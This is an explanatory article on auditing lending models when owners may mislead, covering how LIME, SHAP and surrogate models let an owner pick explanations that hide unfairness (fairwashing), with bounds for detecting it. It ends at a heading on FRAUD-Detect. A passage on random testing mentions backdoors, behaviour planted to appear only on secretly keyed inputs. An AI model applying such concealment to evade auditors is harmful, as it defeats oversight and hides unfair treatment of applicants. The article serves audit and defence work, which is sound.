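# Misleading explanations from model owners and the limits of auditing them

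## What an auditor asks of a model owner

In an audit of an AI model, an outsider tries to check a claim about what the model does. The auditor may be a regulator, a client, or a group of people the model affects. The model owner is the developer or company that controls the model and supplies its decisions, explanations or internal numbers to everyone else. Much of the evidence therefore comes from the party under audit, and what the auditor can establish depends on how much of that evidence would still count if the owner wanted to mislead.

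Suppose a bank uses a model to decide loan applications. The model takes in facts about the applicant, called features, such as income, debts, age and years in the present job. It outputs a score, and the bank lends to people whose score is high enough. One rejected applicant suspects that the bank turns down people from her district, and she complains to a regulator, which asks the bank why it refused her. The bank answers that her income was too low for her debts. That may be the only reason, one true reason among several, or a reason that has little to do with how the model works, and the regulator cannot tell which from the answer alone.

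### What the owner controls

The bank influences every step between the model and the explanation the regulator receives. It trained or bought the model and can replace it. It chooses the method that turns a decision into an explanation, along with that method's settings. Many methods compare the applicant with reference data about other people, which the bank also chooses. The bank also runs the interface through which outsiders submit test applications and read the results.

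Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou (2023), in *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI*, trace this control from the training data to the finished explanation. They observe that an owner with several technically correct explanations can give the one that suits it without falsifying anything. They add that the company giving the explanation does not always own the model. A lender that rents its model from a vendor may have no power over the model or its training data but still be free to choose which explanation it gives.

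Whether this discretion matters depends on what the parties want. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, distinguish cooperative settings from adversarial ones. A company that builds a system for detecting skin cancer wants doctors to understand it, so it has good reason to look for the most helpful explanation. The bank, however, can foresee that the applicant will use its explanation to contest the refusal, so it benefits from giving her one that leaves her nothing to contest. Goethals and colleagues list three motives for manipulating an explanation: to limit liability, to act on the owner's own beliefs, and to raise profits. The liability motive covers fairwashing, the case researchers have studied most. In fairwashing, an owner uses misleading explanations or audit answers to present an unfair model as fair,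 which can keep an applicant from learning of the unfair ground and challenging it.

The bank's incentives are a reason for the regulator to check its answer, but they are not evidence that this particular bank is lying.

### Kinds of access

The applicant knows only one input and one output. A regulator can usually ask for more, and what it receives falls into two main kinds in the literature on auditing.

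With black-box access, the auditor can only send inputs and see outputs. This is enough for the regulator to invent applicants, submit the same application twice with only the district changed, and compare the scores. But the regulator has to assume that the bank's interface scores test applications the same way as real ones.

White-box access means that the auditor sees the full description of the model, including its weights, the numbers set during training. The auditor can then run the model on its own computers and no longer depends on the interface. But the weights of a large model are a very long list of unlabeled numbers, so an auditor can have them and still be far from understanding them. The auditor also needs some assurance that the bank uses the same weights on its customers.

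### Explanations and how to score them

Some models, such as a short list of rules, are simple enough to read directly. For the rest, owners use post-hoc explanations, which they produce after the decision and without changing the model. Most of these are local, meaning they cover a single decision. Bordt and colleagues note that such methods are attractive because they work, at least in principle, with any model and do not require the owner to disclose it. The owner can therefore give an auditor an explanation without giving access to the model.

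LIME and SHAP are two widely used local methods. Both produce an attribution, which gives each feature a number for its share in the decision.

LIME makes many altered copies of the applicant's record, such as one with slightly more income and another with a shorter job history. It runs each copy through the model and records the score. It then fits a simple model to those scores, usually a weighted sum of the features, with the copies closest to the original counting most in the fit. The weights in that sum are the attribution. This method requires only black-box access to the model being explained.

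SHAP uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. Here the features are the players, and the payoff is the difference between this applicant's score and an average score. For each feature, SHAP compares the model's output when that feature is known with the output when it is unknown, and averages the differences over every combination of the other features. It fills in unknown features with values from the reference data, so the applicant's attribution can change if the bank compares her with different people, even if the model and her application stay the same.

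An attribution can be expressed in words as "a loan applicant's low income counted towards her refusal". A counterfactual explanation would be that she would have received the loan if her income had been 10,000 euros higher.

An owner may also offer to explain the whole model at once with a surrogate, a simple model that stands in for the complex one, such as a small decision tree. The usual score for a surrogate is its fidelity, the share of inputs on which it and the model give the same answer. If the bank tries both on 10,000 past applications and they agree on 9,500, the fidelity is 95%. The other 500 may be scattered among all kinds of applicants or may all come from the complainant's district, and the fidelity is 95% either way. The figure also holds only for the inputs on which the bank measured it.

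### The approval gap

The regulator can put one question to the model without any explanation at all: does it approve one group more often than another? The approval gap is the difference between two groups' rates of favourable decisions. In symbols, for groups a and b, it is

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) − P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b),

where Ŷ = 1 stands for an approval and A for the applicant's group. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, give the condition that the two rates be equal under its usual name, statistical parity.

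Suppose the regulator draws 1,000 applicants at random from each of two districts and finds 600 approvals in one and 450 in the other. The gap is 15 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 4 points at the 95% level, so 2,000 honestly reported decisions are enough to show that the gap is real.

A gap in approval rates between groups does not show that the bank has done wrong. Statistical parity, which requires equal approval rates, is one of several definitions of fairness. Another, equalised odds, compares approval rates separately among people who would repay and among people who would not. Popoola and Sheppard report that statistical parity, equalised odds and calibration (roughly, that a given score means the same risk in every group) cannot all hold when the groups differ in how often they repay. A gap of zero does not show that the bank has acted fairly, either. In their hypothetical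 example, two loan applicants are identical except for their group, and both get the loan, yet debt counts more heavily against one than the other.

### What random tests miss

An approval gap is an average over many people, and averages are cheap to measure. Rare behaviour is much harder to find. Suppose that the model does something objectionable on a share p of all inputs. A single input drawn at random misses it with probability 1 − p. If the auditor draws n inputs independently, the probabilities multiply, and the chance that every test misses is

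(1 − p)^n.

Suppose p is one in a million and the auditor runs a million tests. The chance of missing the behaviour is then 0.999999 to the power of one million, or about 37%. For small p, the chance of a miss after n tests is very close to e^(−pn), so about 3 million tests bring it down to 5%, and about 4.6 million bring it down to 1%. An auditor who has run n tests and found nothing can conclude, with 95% confidence, that the behaviour occurs on fewer than about 3/n of inputs, but not that it never occurs.

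Even then, random testing works only if the test inputs come from the same population as the real ones and the model treats both in the same way. The auditor also has to recognise the behaviour, and a single unfair refusal looks just like a fair one until the auditor can compare it with the decision on a similar applicant. A rare behaviour can still be harmful. A backdoor, for example, is a planted behaviour that appears only on inputs prepared with a secret key. The probability p that a random input triggers it can be so small that random testing is hopeless, but anyone who holds the key can trigger it at will.

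An auditor usually can't test every possible input. Bordt and colleagues note that decision systems typically describe a person by dozens or hundreds of features. With only 100 yes-or-no features, there are 2^100 possible applicants, or about 1.3 × 10^30. Testing them all at a billion per second would take about 40 trillion years.

Computer scientists call a procedure efficient if its running time grows at most polynomially with the size of the problem, meaning no faster than some fixed power of it, such as the square or the cube. Doubling the number of features makes a cubic procedure take eight times as long. Exhaustive testing is not efficient, because its running time doubles with each yes-or-no feature added. The definition is generous, since it includes procedures whose running time grows with the hundredth power of the problem's size, which are useless in practice. A proof that no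 efficient auditor can find something therefore rules out every test that anyone could run at scale, along with many that are too slow to use.

### What EU law requires

Two European Union laws are relevant to the regulator's position. One gives people a right to an explanation, and the other requires certain companies to undergo audits.

The AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions made using AI. The current text, in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, covers decisions that a company takes on the basis of output from a high-risk AI system listed in Annex III. If such a decision has legal or similarly significant effects on a person, and she believes it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights, she may obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the part the system played and of the main elements of the decision. The company that uses the system must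 provide the explanation, so this duty applies to a bank that rents its model even if the bank has never seen the weights. Article 86 doesn't prescribe a method of explanation or give the applicant a right to test the model.

Annex III includes credit scoring, but the right does not yet help a refused borrower. The AI Act, including Article 86, has applied in general since 2 August 2026. The rules that define which systems are high-risk were due to apply on the same day, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems. Until those rules apply, no system counts as high-risk and Article 86 has no practical effect, according to the European Commission's *AI Omnibus Q&A session* (2025). Those slides describe the proposed change, but the final law postpones the same rules, so the point still holds. Older models may remain exempt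 for longer, because the amended Act, as worded, covers a private bank's system already in use before 2 December 2027 only if its design changes significantly afterwards.

Article 86 also applies only where no other EU law already provides a right to explanation. Bordt and colleagues regard the legal position as unsettled, but mention that some readers find such a right in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation.

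The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, imposes the duty to undergo audits, but it does not apply to banks. Under Article 37, which Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)* reprints, very large online platforms and search engines must pay for an independent audit at least once a year and give the auditors access to all relevant data and premises. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) extends that access to algorithmic systems and test environments, with staff on hand to operate them. Auditors therefore get far more than black-box access. The standard of proof is still modest. The auditor should reach a "high, but not absolute" level of confidence that the audit has not overlooked a misstatement.

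The audited company also keeps some influence. It hires its own auditor, and the audit criteria build on benchmarks that the company itself submits. Article 37 limits this influence by banning fees that depend on the result and by barring the auditor from selling the company other services on the same matters in the year before or after the audit. The company must publish the report within three months of receiving it. According to the Council of the European Union's text of the Act, the company may remove confidential passages, but the authorities receive the complete version.

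### Truth and omission

Suppose a bank tells a regulator that its model refused an applicant a loan because her income was too low for her debts. An auditor asks whether that explanation is true of the model and whether the model does anything the explanation leaves out.

Because the bank has made a definite claim, the auditor can test it by resubmitting the application with a higher income and everything else unchanged. If no plausible income turns the refusal into an approval, the explanation is doubtful.

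An omission gives the auditor no such starting point. The statement about income can be true while the model also lowers the score of everyone from one district, and nothing in the statement would lead the regulator to try changing the district. One pair of applications that differ only in district but get different scores would prove that the bank left something out. The auditor could rule out omissions only by knowing the model's output on every possible input, or by finding in the weights a reason why no such pair exists.

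## Why the same decisions support many explanations

An owner can often choose among several technically correct explanations, and the formulas behind LIME and SHAP show where the choices come in.

### What LIME minimises

Write f for the bank's model and x for the applicant's record. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, define a LIME explanation as the simple model h that minimises

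L(f, h, π_x) + Ω(h).

The term L measures how badly h imitates f:

L(f, h, π_x) = Σ π_x(z) · (f(z) − h(z′))².

The sum runs over the altered copies z of the record. The symbol z′ stands for a simplified version of z, such as a list of which words a text contains. The weight of each copy is

π_x(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²).

Here D measures distance, and the kernel width σ determines how quickly the weight falls off with distance. The term Ω(h) penalises complexity. Ribeiro and colleagues use weighted sums for h, in which at most K features have nonzero weights.

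The user therefore chooses the distance, the kernel width, the number of copies and K. The width alone can reverse an explanation. Suppose an applicant has three credit cards, and the model would score her 0.7 with one card, 0.4 with two, 0.5 with three, 0.6 with four and 0.3 with five, if nothing else changed. With a kernel width of σ = 1, a copy one card away has a weight of 0.37 and a copy two cards away has a weight of 0.02, and the best-fitting straight line rises by about 0.07 per card. With σ = 3, the weights are 0.89 and 0.64, and the line falls by about 0.05 per card. The bank can therefore follow the method correctly and report either that an extra card would count in her favor or that it would count against her.

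A straight line fits these scores poorly, accounting for about 45% of the weighted variation in the narrow version and 23% in the wide one. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a model may be too irregular for any weighted sum to describe it, even close to the applicant, and suggest showing the user how well the simple model fits. A bank that left out that figure would hide the main warning that the explanation fits poorly.

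### What SHAP averages over

For a model with a set N of n features, the Shapley value of feature i is

φ_i = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · ( v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ),

where the sum runs over every set S of features that does not contain i. The quantity v(S) is the model's output when only the features in S are known. If the features become known one at a time in random order, the fraction in square brackets is the probability that exactly those in S come before i.

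Supporters of the method often point out that the Shapley value is the only rule that meets a short list of reasonable conditions. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, reply that this is true only for a given v, and that people define v in many ways. A model needs a value for every feature to produce a score, so someone has to decide what it means for a feature to be unknown. Because different decisions give very different attributions, Sundararajan and Najmi call the uniqueness result "meaningless" as a defence of any one of them.

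SHAP users mostly choose between two definitions. Independent averaging keeps the applicant's known features and fills in the others from the reference data, whatever the known values are:

v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_rest) ].

Conditional averaging fills them in only from people who share the applicant's known values:

v(S) = E[ f(X) | X_S = x_S ].

Suppose the applicant is 19 and her job history counts as unknown. Independent averaging combines her age with the job histories of everyone in the data, including people who have held the same job for thirty years. Conditional averaging uses only the job histories of other 19-year-olds.

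The two definitions generally agree only if the features are statistically independent, which the features of real people seldom are. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, conclude that a reported Shapley value is "underdetermined" unless the definition used is specified.

### Two features that are always equal

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, show the difference with a model of two yes-or-no features. Applied to the bank, x1 is 1 if the applicant lives in a certain district, and x2 is 1 if she has her account at the branch there. In the data the two are always equal, and (0, 0) and (1, 1) are equally likely. If an output of 1 means refusal, the model f = x1 refuses people from the district, and the model g = x2 refuses customers of the branch. Both models make the same decision on every real applicant.

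For an applicant at (1, 1), both models output 1. The average output is 0.5, so SHAP divides the difference of 0.5 between the two features.

Under independent averaging, the output of f goes from 0.5 to 1 when x1 becomes known, whether or not x2 is already known. Learning x2 never changes the output. The attributions for f are therefore (0.5, 0), and by the same reasoning the attributions for g are (0, 0.5).

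Under conditional averaging, knowing either feature reveals the other. Whichever comes first moves the output from 0.5 to 1, and the second adds nothing. Each feature comes first in half of the orders, so each gets 0.25 in both f and g. The branch therefore gets half the credit in a model that never uses it.

Independent averaging distinguishes f from g because it evaluates them on (1, 0) and (0, 1), records that no real applicant has. The bank can exploit this by replacing f with g. It will refuse exactly the same people as before, and it can correctly report that their district had no effect. The switch does not change the approval gap, because with either model the bank refuses everyone from the district and approves everyone else.

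Gradients are ambiguous in the same way. The gradient of a model lists how fast its output changes as each input changes, and many explanation methods for neural networks start from it. The gradient of f is (1, 0) and that of g is (0, 1), so the attributions differ even though the decisions agree. But the real data vary only along the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1). The part of each gradient along that line describes how the output differs between real applicants, while the rest describes changes that never occur in the data. Projecting the gradients onto the line removes the rest and turns both into (0.5, 0.5). Any weighted average of the two models gives the same result, such as one that gives the district a weight of 0.9 and the branch 0.1.

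| Attribution at (1, 1) | f = x1 | g = x2 |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP, independent averaging | (0.5, 0) | (0, 0.5) |
| SHAP, conditional averaging | (0.25, 0.25) | (0.25, 0.25) |
| Gradient | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Gradient projected onto the data | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) |

Projection removes the ambiguity but, like conditional averaging, it credits both features whichever one the model uses. With real data, someone also has to estimate the directions in which the data vary, and these may differ between applicants.

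### Which average suits an audit

Janzing and colleagues argue for independent averaging on causal grounds. A model's inputs cause its output, so the way to find one input's effect is to set it directly and leave the others unchanged. Conditional averaging doesn't do this, because fixing one feature also shifts the features correlated with it and mixes in their effects. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) also favors independent averaging, arguing that conditional averaging mistakes correlation for causation.

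Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the right choice between independent and conditional averaging depends on the purpose. They trained a model to predict defaults on loans from the lending site LendingClub and used each method to rank every applicant's features by their Shapley values. They then set the features to their average values one by one, starting from the top of each ranking. The predicted risk of default fell much further with the ranking from independent averaging, so that ranking is more useful to an applicant who wants to know what to change. In another test, they simulated a drug response that depended on 40 out of 1,000 genes. Conditional averaging found more of the right genes because it spread credit over genes that carry the same information.

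Chen and colleagues also fitted a linear model of mortality to survey data on 25,535 people, leaving out body mass index. Conditional averaging still assigned importance to body mass index. They think this can help in looking for bias, because a model can depend on a sensitive feature through correlated features even when its developer has left the sensitive one out.

An auditor may want to know whether the bank's model uses the applicant's district, or whether its refusals follow district lines by any route. Independent averaging suits the first question, and conditional averaging comes closer to answering the second. If the bank chooses which question to answer, it can pick the method that gives the district a smaller share. Conditional averaging cuts that share from 0.5 to 0.25 for a bank running f, and independent averaging cuts it to zero for a bank running g. Sundararajan and Najmi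 warn that conditional averaging can also mislead in the other direction, by making an auditor believe that a model uses a feature it doesn't use.

Conditional averaging is also harder to carry out, because it needs other people who share the applicant's feature values. If incomes and debts are recorded to the cent, there may be no such people. Sundararajan and Najmi show that when nobody else in the data shares any of the applicant's values, every feature gets the same attribution, whatever the model does. The usual fix is to count near matches, but then someone has to decide how close a match must be. In their test on diabetes data, the attributions changed with that choice.

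### The owner's room for choice

Bordt and colleagues generalize from such cases, arguing that a complicated model usually has no single true reason for a decision, so there is no standard for judging which of two reasonable explanations is more correct. They compare the problem to clustering, the task of sorting data into groups that nobody has defined in advance. An auditor can rule out explanation methods that fail basic checks, such as those whose output hardly depends on the model. But many methods remain, and an owner can choose the most convenient one without breaking any of its rules.

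The evidence comes from small, widely used datasets. On US census data with 12 features, four explanation methods gave four different attributions for the same prediction by the same model. A version of SHAP attributed a large share of the prediction to age, while a method based on counterfactuals ranked capital gains first. Counterfactual explanations give the model owner even more to choose from. On a German credit dataset with 20 features, there were more than 100 different ones for each person. The bank could give an applicant any of them, including one based on something she can't change.

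The choice of model also affects the explanation. On data about diabetes patients, a linear model and a random forest, which combines many decision trees, agreed on 94% of predictions, but their SHAP attributions could still differ clearly for a patient on whom they agreed. In the German credit data, fewer than half of the counterfactual explanations that worked for one model also worked for another that made the same decision about the same person.

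Bordt and colleagues also built a small artificial dataset in which changing the reference data moved almost all the credit from one feature to another. A linear model shows how this can happen. With independent averaging, Chen and colleagues give a feature's attribution as its weight times the difference between the applicant's value and the reference average. Suppose a bank's score adds 2 points for every 10,000 euros of income and subtracts 3 for every 10,000 euros of debt. An applicant earns 30,000 and owes 20,000. If the reference group earns 30,000 and owes 10,000 on average, her income contributes 0 and her debts −3. If the reference group instead earns 45,000 and owes 20,000 on average, her income contributes −3 and her debts 0, so the bank can truthfully blame either her income or her debts, depending on which reference group it uses.

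These results show that owners have room to choose among explanations, but most concern single people or single models, so they don't show how often an honest choice of method would let an owner hide something important. Sarpong and Commey cite a broader comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 means the same order of features and 0 means no relation. They caution against reading too much into such figures, because methods that measure different things should give different answers. In their view, a disagreement is informative only when both methods explain the same output with the same features, reference data and definition of an unknown feature.

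Bordt and colleagues accept that the methods measure different things and say this is the point they are making. A researcher can run several methods and learn something from each, but an applicant gets only one explanation, and the bank has decided what it measures.

### Fixing the method in advance

A regulator could remove much of this choice by prescribing the method, its settings and the reference data before the bank explains its decisions. The bank could then no longer use SHAP for one applicant and LIME for the next, or compute several attributions and choose which to send. An auditor with access to the model could repeat the calculation and compare the result with the bank's explanation.

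Such a specification can be short. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist, and their completed example for credit risk fits into a paragraph. It specifies a tree-based model with 14 features, 1,000 reference records from the training data, independent averaging and an exact calculation. They also warn that income and debt-to-income ratio are correlated at 0.71, so the method understates their joint effect. But the checklist requires only disclosure. A bank could try ten specifications and publish the most convenient one in full, so someone other than the bank has to set a rule before the explanation is produced.

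Bordt and colleagues doubt that anyone could defend one set of choices as the only reasonable one, although they mention work on principled ways to choose LIME's kernel width. A regulator could still stop the bank from picking the set it prefers by using a reasonable rule that the bank did not choose, even if other rules would be as good.

Their stronger objection is that the bank still chooses the model. If a neural network performs well on the bank's data, an examiner will find it hard to argue that the bank should have trained a different one, even though the explanations would have changed. How much this matters depends on the method the regulator prescribes. A bank can move the district's attribution from 0.5 to 0 under independent averaging by replacing f with g. The same replacement doesn't change the attribution under conditional averaging, which depends only on the model's output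 for real records. This protection is complete only if the two models agree on all real cases, and the pair in the diabetes example agreed on 94%. The regulator would also have to accept that conditional averaging gives some credit to features the model does not use.

A prescribed explanation method works well against owners who pick explanations case by case, but less well against owners who pick among models. It also needs enforcement. Cryptographic proofs can show that an owner used the declared settings, but not that those settings reveal what an auditor needs to know.

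Bordt and colleagues recommend that the examiner set the explanations aside. She would need to query the model to check whether an explanation fits it at all, and if she can query it, she can test its decisions directly with her own data and tests. This advice is clearly right in the two-feature example, because the attributions depend on the method and the model, while the difference in refusals between the district and everywhere else appears in every version.

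### Testing measures of explanation quality

So far the owner has only chosen among reasonable explanations, but some explanations are wrong about the model. According to the survey by Popoola and Sheppard, researchers have shown that LIME, SHAP and gradient attributions can all hide a model's reliance on a protected feature, such as race or sex. Surrogate models can also hide unfairness. An auditor might hope to catch such cases with a measure of explanation quality, which scores how well an explanation matches the model.

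Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, tested whether such measures can do this. A Rashomon set is a group of models that make similar predictions, like f and g. Many existing measures compare an explanation with a known correct one, which an auditor does not have. For linear models, researchers often treat the model's own weights as the correct explanation, but the scores can be coarse. In one example from the paper, an explanation that ranks one feature above another gets the same scores for a model with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 as for one with weights of 0.5 and 0.3.

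They therefore tested three measures that need no correct explanation:

- PGI changes the features that the explanation calls important and records how much the model's output moves. A large movement is a good score.
- PGU changes the features that the explanation calls unimportant. A small movement is a good score.
- AXE, the researchers' own measure, checks whether the features named as important are enough to predict the model's decisions. For each person, it finds the most similar people in the dataset, looking only at the named features, and predicts the decision from theirs. The score is the share of decisions it gets right.

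The test used the German credit data and two criminal-justice datasets, COMPAS and Communities and Crime. The researchers set up ten models that decided by a protected feature alone but led LIME or SHAP to name one or two harmless features instead. The credit models favoured men, and the criminal-justice models favoured white people. The researchers wrote the competing explanations by hand, each naming a single feature as important. A measure passed on a model if it scored the explanation naming the protected feature above those naming the harmless ones.

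| Measure | Models on which it passed | Models on which it failed |
|---|---|---|
| PGI | 7 | 3 |
| PGU | 3 | 7 |
| AXE | 10 | 0 |

PGI and PGU together gave the wrong answer in half of their 20 tests. On one of the credit models, PGI scored the correct explanation 0.032 and the misleading one 0.148. Some of its passes were narrow, such as 0.006 against 0.001 on one of the COMPAS models. AXE's margins were wide, with correct explanations scoring between 0.955 and 1 and misleading ones between 0.68 and 0.77.

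This is good evidence that a high score on PGI or PGU should not reassure an auditor. The evidence for AXE is narrower. Rawal and colleagues tested it on models that depended on one feature, with explanations that named one feature, but a real credit model may spread its reliance on a protected feature over many others. AXE also ranks only the explanations it is given, so the auditor has to think of the protected feature and propose it as a candidate. Finally, AXE uses the decisions the owner reports, so it doesn't help if those are false.

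AXE cannot distinguish the two explanations in the two-feature example either. f makes the same decision for everyone from the same district, so an explanation that names the district predicts every decision and scores 1. An explanation that names the branch also scores 1, because grouping people by branch produces the same groups.

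## Fairwashing with a surrogate model, and how to expose it

A bank can explain its lending model with a surrogate, a simpler model such as a short list of rules. Unlike an explanation of one refusal, a surrogate covers every applicant, and a regulator can check it by counting how often its decisions match the original model's. This match rate, called fidelity, can be high even when the surrogate's gap in approval rates between groups differs from the original model's.

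### Where the term comes from

Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019), in *Fairwashing*, introduced the word for promoting the false impression that a company's models are fair. In their main scenario, people who suspect discrimination demand an explanation, and the company answers with a surrogate model. This counts as fairwashing if the surrogate has high fidelity (the share of those people's cases on which it agrees with the original model) and a significantly smaller gap in approval rates between the two groups being compared, though they set no figure for either condition. They blamed a loophole in the EU's data protection law, which did not spell out what makes an explanation valid. Researchers now also use the word for falsified audit answers, as in *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (2023).

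### How few decisions it takes

Suppose the bank's model judges 1,000 applicants, 500 from a northern district and 500 from a southern one. It approves 300 northerners (60%) and 200 southerners (40%), a gap of 20 percentage points. The bank gives the regulator a surrogate that refuses 100 of the northerners the model approved and agrees with the model on everyone else. The surrogate approves 200 people from each district, so it shows no gap, and its fidelity is 90% because it matches the model on 900 of the 1,000 applicants.

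When the disadvantaged group is smaller, a surrogate can hide the same 20-point gap while disagreeing with the model less often. If 900 applicants are northerners and 100 are southerners, the same rates give 540 and 40 approvals. A surrogate that approves 20 more southerners raises their rate to 60%, matching the northerners' rate. It agrees with the model on the other 980 applicants, so its fidelity is 98%.

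### A bound for the auditor

The regulator can work out how much a surrogate might be hiding. For any group, let p be the model's approval rate, q the surrogate's approval rate, and d the share of the group on which the two disagree. People on whom they agree count equally towards p and q, so p and q differ by at most d. For groups a and b,

p_a − p_b = (q_a − q_b) + (p_a − q_a) − (p_b − q_b).

The last two brackets can be no larger than d_a and d_b in either direction, so

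|p_a − p_b| ≤ |q_a − q_b| + d_a + d_b.

The model's true gap is therefore at most the surrogate's gap plus the disagreement rates within the two groups. In the first example, this bound is 0 + 20 + 0 = 20 points, which equals the gap the bank hid.

If the bank reports only overall fidelity, the regulator has to assume that the surrogate and the model disagree only on members of the smaller group, where disagreements can affect the gap most. If the surrogate shows no gap and its overall fidelity is F, the model's gap could be as large as (1 − F)/s, where s is the smaller group's share of the population.

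| Overall fidelity | Smaller group is 50% | Smaller group is 10% | Smaller group is 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20 points | any gap | any gap |
| 98% | 4 points | 20 points | any gap |
| 99.9% | 0.2 points | 1 point | 10 points |

An owner should therefore report fidelity separately for each group, and the regulator should add the two disagreement rates as well as compare them. Suppose the surrogate refuses 50 northerners whom the model approved and approves 50 southerners whom the model refused. Fidelity is then equal, at 90% in both districts, but the surrogate again shows no gap. The two disagreement rates of 10% add up to the 20-point gap it hides.

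The bound is a worst case, because mistakes in opposite directions cancel. Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) prove an exact version in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*. Each person scores +1 if the surrogate approves them and the model refused them, −1 if the surrogate refuses them and the model approved them, and 0 if the two agree. The surrogate's gap minus the model's gap equals the average score in one group minus the average score in the other. A bank that reported its disagreements by group and by direction would therefore reveal the model's gap.

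*Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, describes overall agreement with the original model as a common test of surrogates. It also mentions a variant that measures agreement separately for each class of decision. That variant would give separate figures for approvals and refusals, but not for northerners and southerners.

### How much unfairness real surrogates have hidden

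Aïvodji and colleagues looked for misleading surrogates on two datasets. Adult Income covers 32,561 people from the 1994 US census, and the model predicts whether each earns more than $50,000 a year. ProPublica Recidivism covers 6,167 offenders in Florida, and the model predicts whether each will reoffend within two years. The models were random forests, and the surrogates were short lists of if-then rules. Among the surrogates that at least halved the model's gap, the researchers picked the one with the highest fidelity.

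| Dataset | Groups | Model's gap | Surrogate's gap | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income | sex | 13 points | 5.8 points | 90.8% |
| ProPublica Recidivism | race | 17 points | 8.0 points | 74.8% |

The recidivism surrogate gives a different prediction from the model for a quarter of the people, and a careful regulator might reject it for that alone. The census surrogate is more worrying. A tool that ranks features by their influence placed sex second in the census model and last in the surrogate.

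Surrogates that hid more of the gap had lower fidelity, though longer rule lists restored some of that fidelity. On the census data, the researchers also found usable surrogates for three other types of model (a support vector machine, gradient-boosted trees and a neural network) and for several other measures of fairness.

A single complainant is easier to mislead, because the surrogate only has to match the model's decision about that person. Aïvodji and colleagues took 2,634 women from the census data and 285 Black people from the recidivism data. All had received unfavourable predictions, and the model's gap among people similar to them was above 5 points. For every one of them, the researchers found a surrogate that gave the same decision as the model and looked fairer. Among similar people, the surrogate's gap was zero in the census data and at most half the model's in the recidivism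 data.

The surrogates matched the model slightly less well on people outside the group that had complained, so Aïvodji and colleagues thought an explanation might start to fail as more people complained. Four of the same researchers tested this in 2021 while measuring how much fidelity an owner has to give up to hide a given amount of unfairness. They found that misleading surrogates also worked on new people, so an owner could reuse one to justify later decisions. The surrogates also worked for other models, including some whose predictions hadn't been used to build them.

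Some of this transfer follows from simple arithmetic. If a surrogate agrees with one bank's model on 95% of applicants, and a second bank's model agrees with the first on 95%, then the surrogate agrees with the second model on at least 90%. The surrogate's approval gap is the same whichever model it is supposed to explain.

*On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) describes how to assess the risk in a particular case by measuring the range of fairness among surrogates of similar fidelity. If surrogates with 95% fidelity show gaps from 2 to 18 points, the gap in the surrogate the bank presents is weak evidence about the model.

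### Honest surrogates are uneven too

Lower fidelity in one group does not prove deceit. Balagopalan and colleagues fitted surrogates without trying to hide anything and compared their fidelity across groups. Their surrogates for whole models were small decision trees and models that add up one curve per feature, and they used these to explain logistic regressions and neural networks. The data covered income, recidivism, intensive-care patients and law students taking the bar exam.

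In the law student data, which has five racial groups, fidelity in the worst-served group was up to 13.5 points below the average. In the other three datasets, the shortfall never exceeded 1.5 points. With LIME, the shortfall reached 21.4 points, again among the law students. The group with the worst explanations was not always the minority, and training the decision trees on equal numbers from each group did not reliably help. *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the quality of the justifications language models gave for their decisions also varied with the demographic group, even when the prompt gave no hint of what the user wanted to hear.

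A regulator who used unequal fidelity as a test would therefore accuse some honest owners. The direction of the errors is a better guide. In the three datasets with two groups each, the average signed error of the honest surrogates differed between the groups by only 0.1 to 1.9 points. The theorem of Balagopalan and colleagues implies that those surrogates misstated the model's approval gap by the same amounts. The two misleading surrogates from 2019 misstated it by about 7 and 9 points. The comparison is rough because the studies prepared their data differently. Among the law students, the figure for honest surrogates was also higher, at 4.9 points.

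### Why surrogates tend to understate the gap

In 2022, Shamsabadi, Yaghini and colleagues, in *Washing The Unwashable*, explained why even an honest surrogate often looks fairer than its model. For each group, let T be the share of the people the model approved whom the surrogate also approves, and let F be the share of the people the model refused whom the surrogate approves. A perfect surrogate has T = 1 and F = 0. The surrogate's approval rate in a group is

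q = p·T + (1 − p)·F.

If T and F are the same in both groups, subtracting one group's rate from the other's gives

q_a − q_b = (T − F)·(p_a − p_b).

For any imperfect surrogate, T − F is below 1, so the surrogate's gap is smaller than the model's. With T = 0.9 and F = 0.1, a 20-point gap in the model becomes a 16-point gap in the surrogate, even if nobody intends it. Shamsabadi and colleagues conclude that as long as the model has a gap, nobody can completely eliminate fairwashing, in the broad sense of a surrogate that understates the gap.

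That conclusion is too strong for surrogates whose error rates differ between groups. Suppose that in each district of 500 the surrogate wrongly refuses 25 people and wrongly approves 25 others. It still approves 300 northerners and 200 southerners, so it reproduces the gap exactly with 90% fidelity. But Shamsabadi and colleagues found that their honest surrogates usually looked fairer than the models. They suggest that simple surrogates may lack the capacity to reproduce the whole gap.

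The equation also shows that a surrogate with the same T and F in both groups can erase a real gap only if T equals F. Such a surrogate would approve people equally often whether the model had approved or refused them, so it would explain nothing. A surrogate that tracks the model but hides a real gap must therefore have different error rates in the two groups, which an auditor can look for.

### How FRAUD-Detect works

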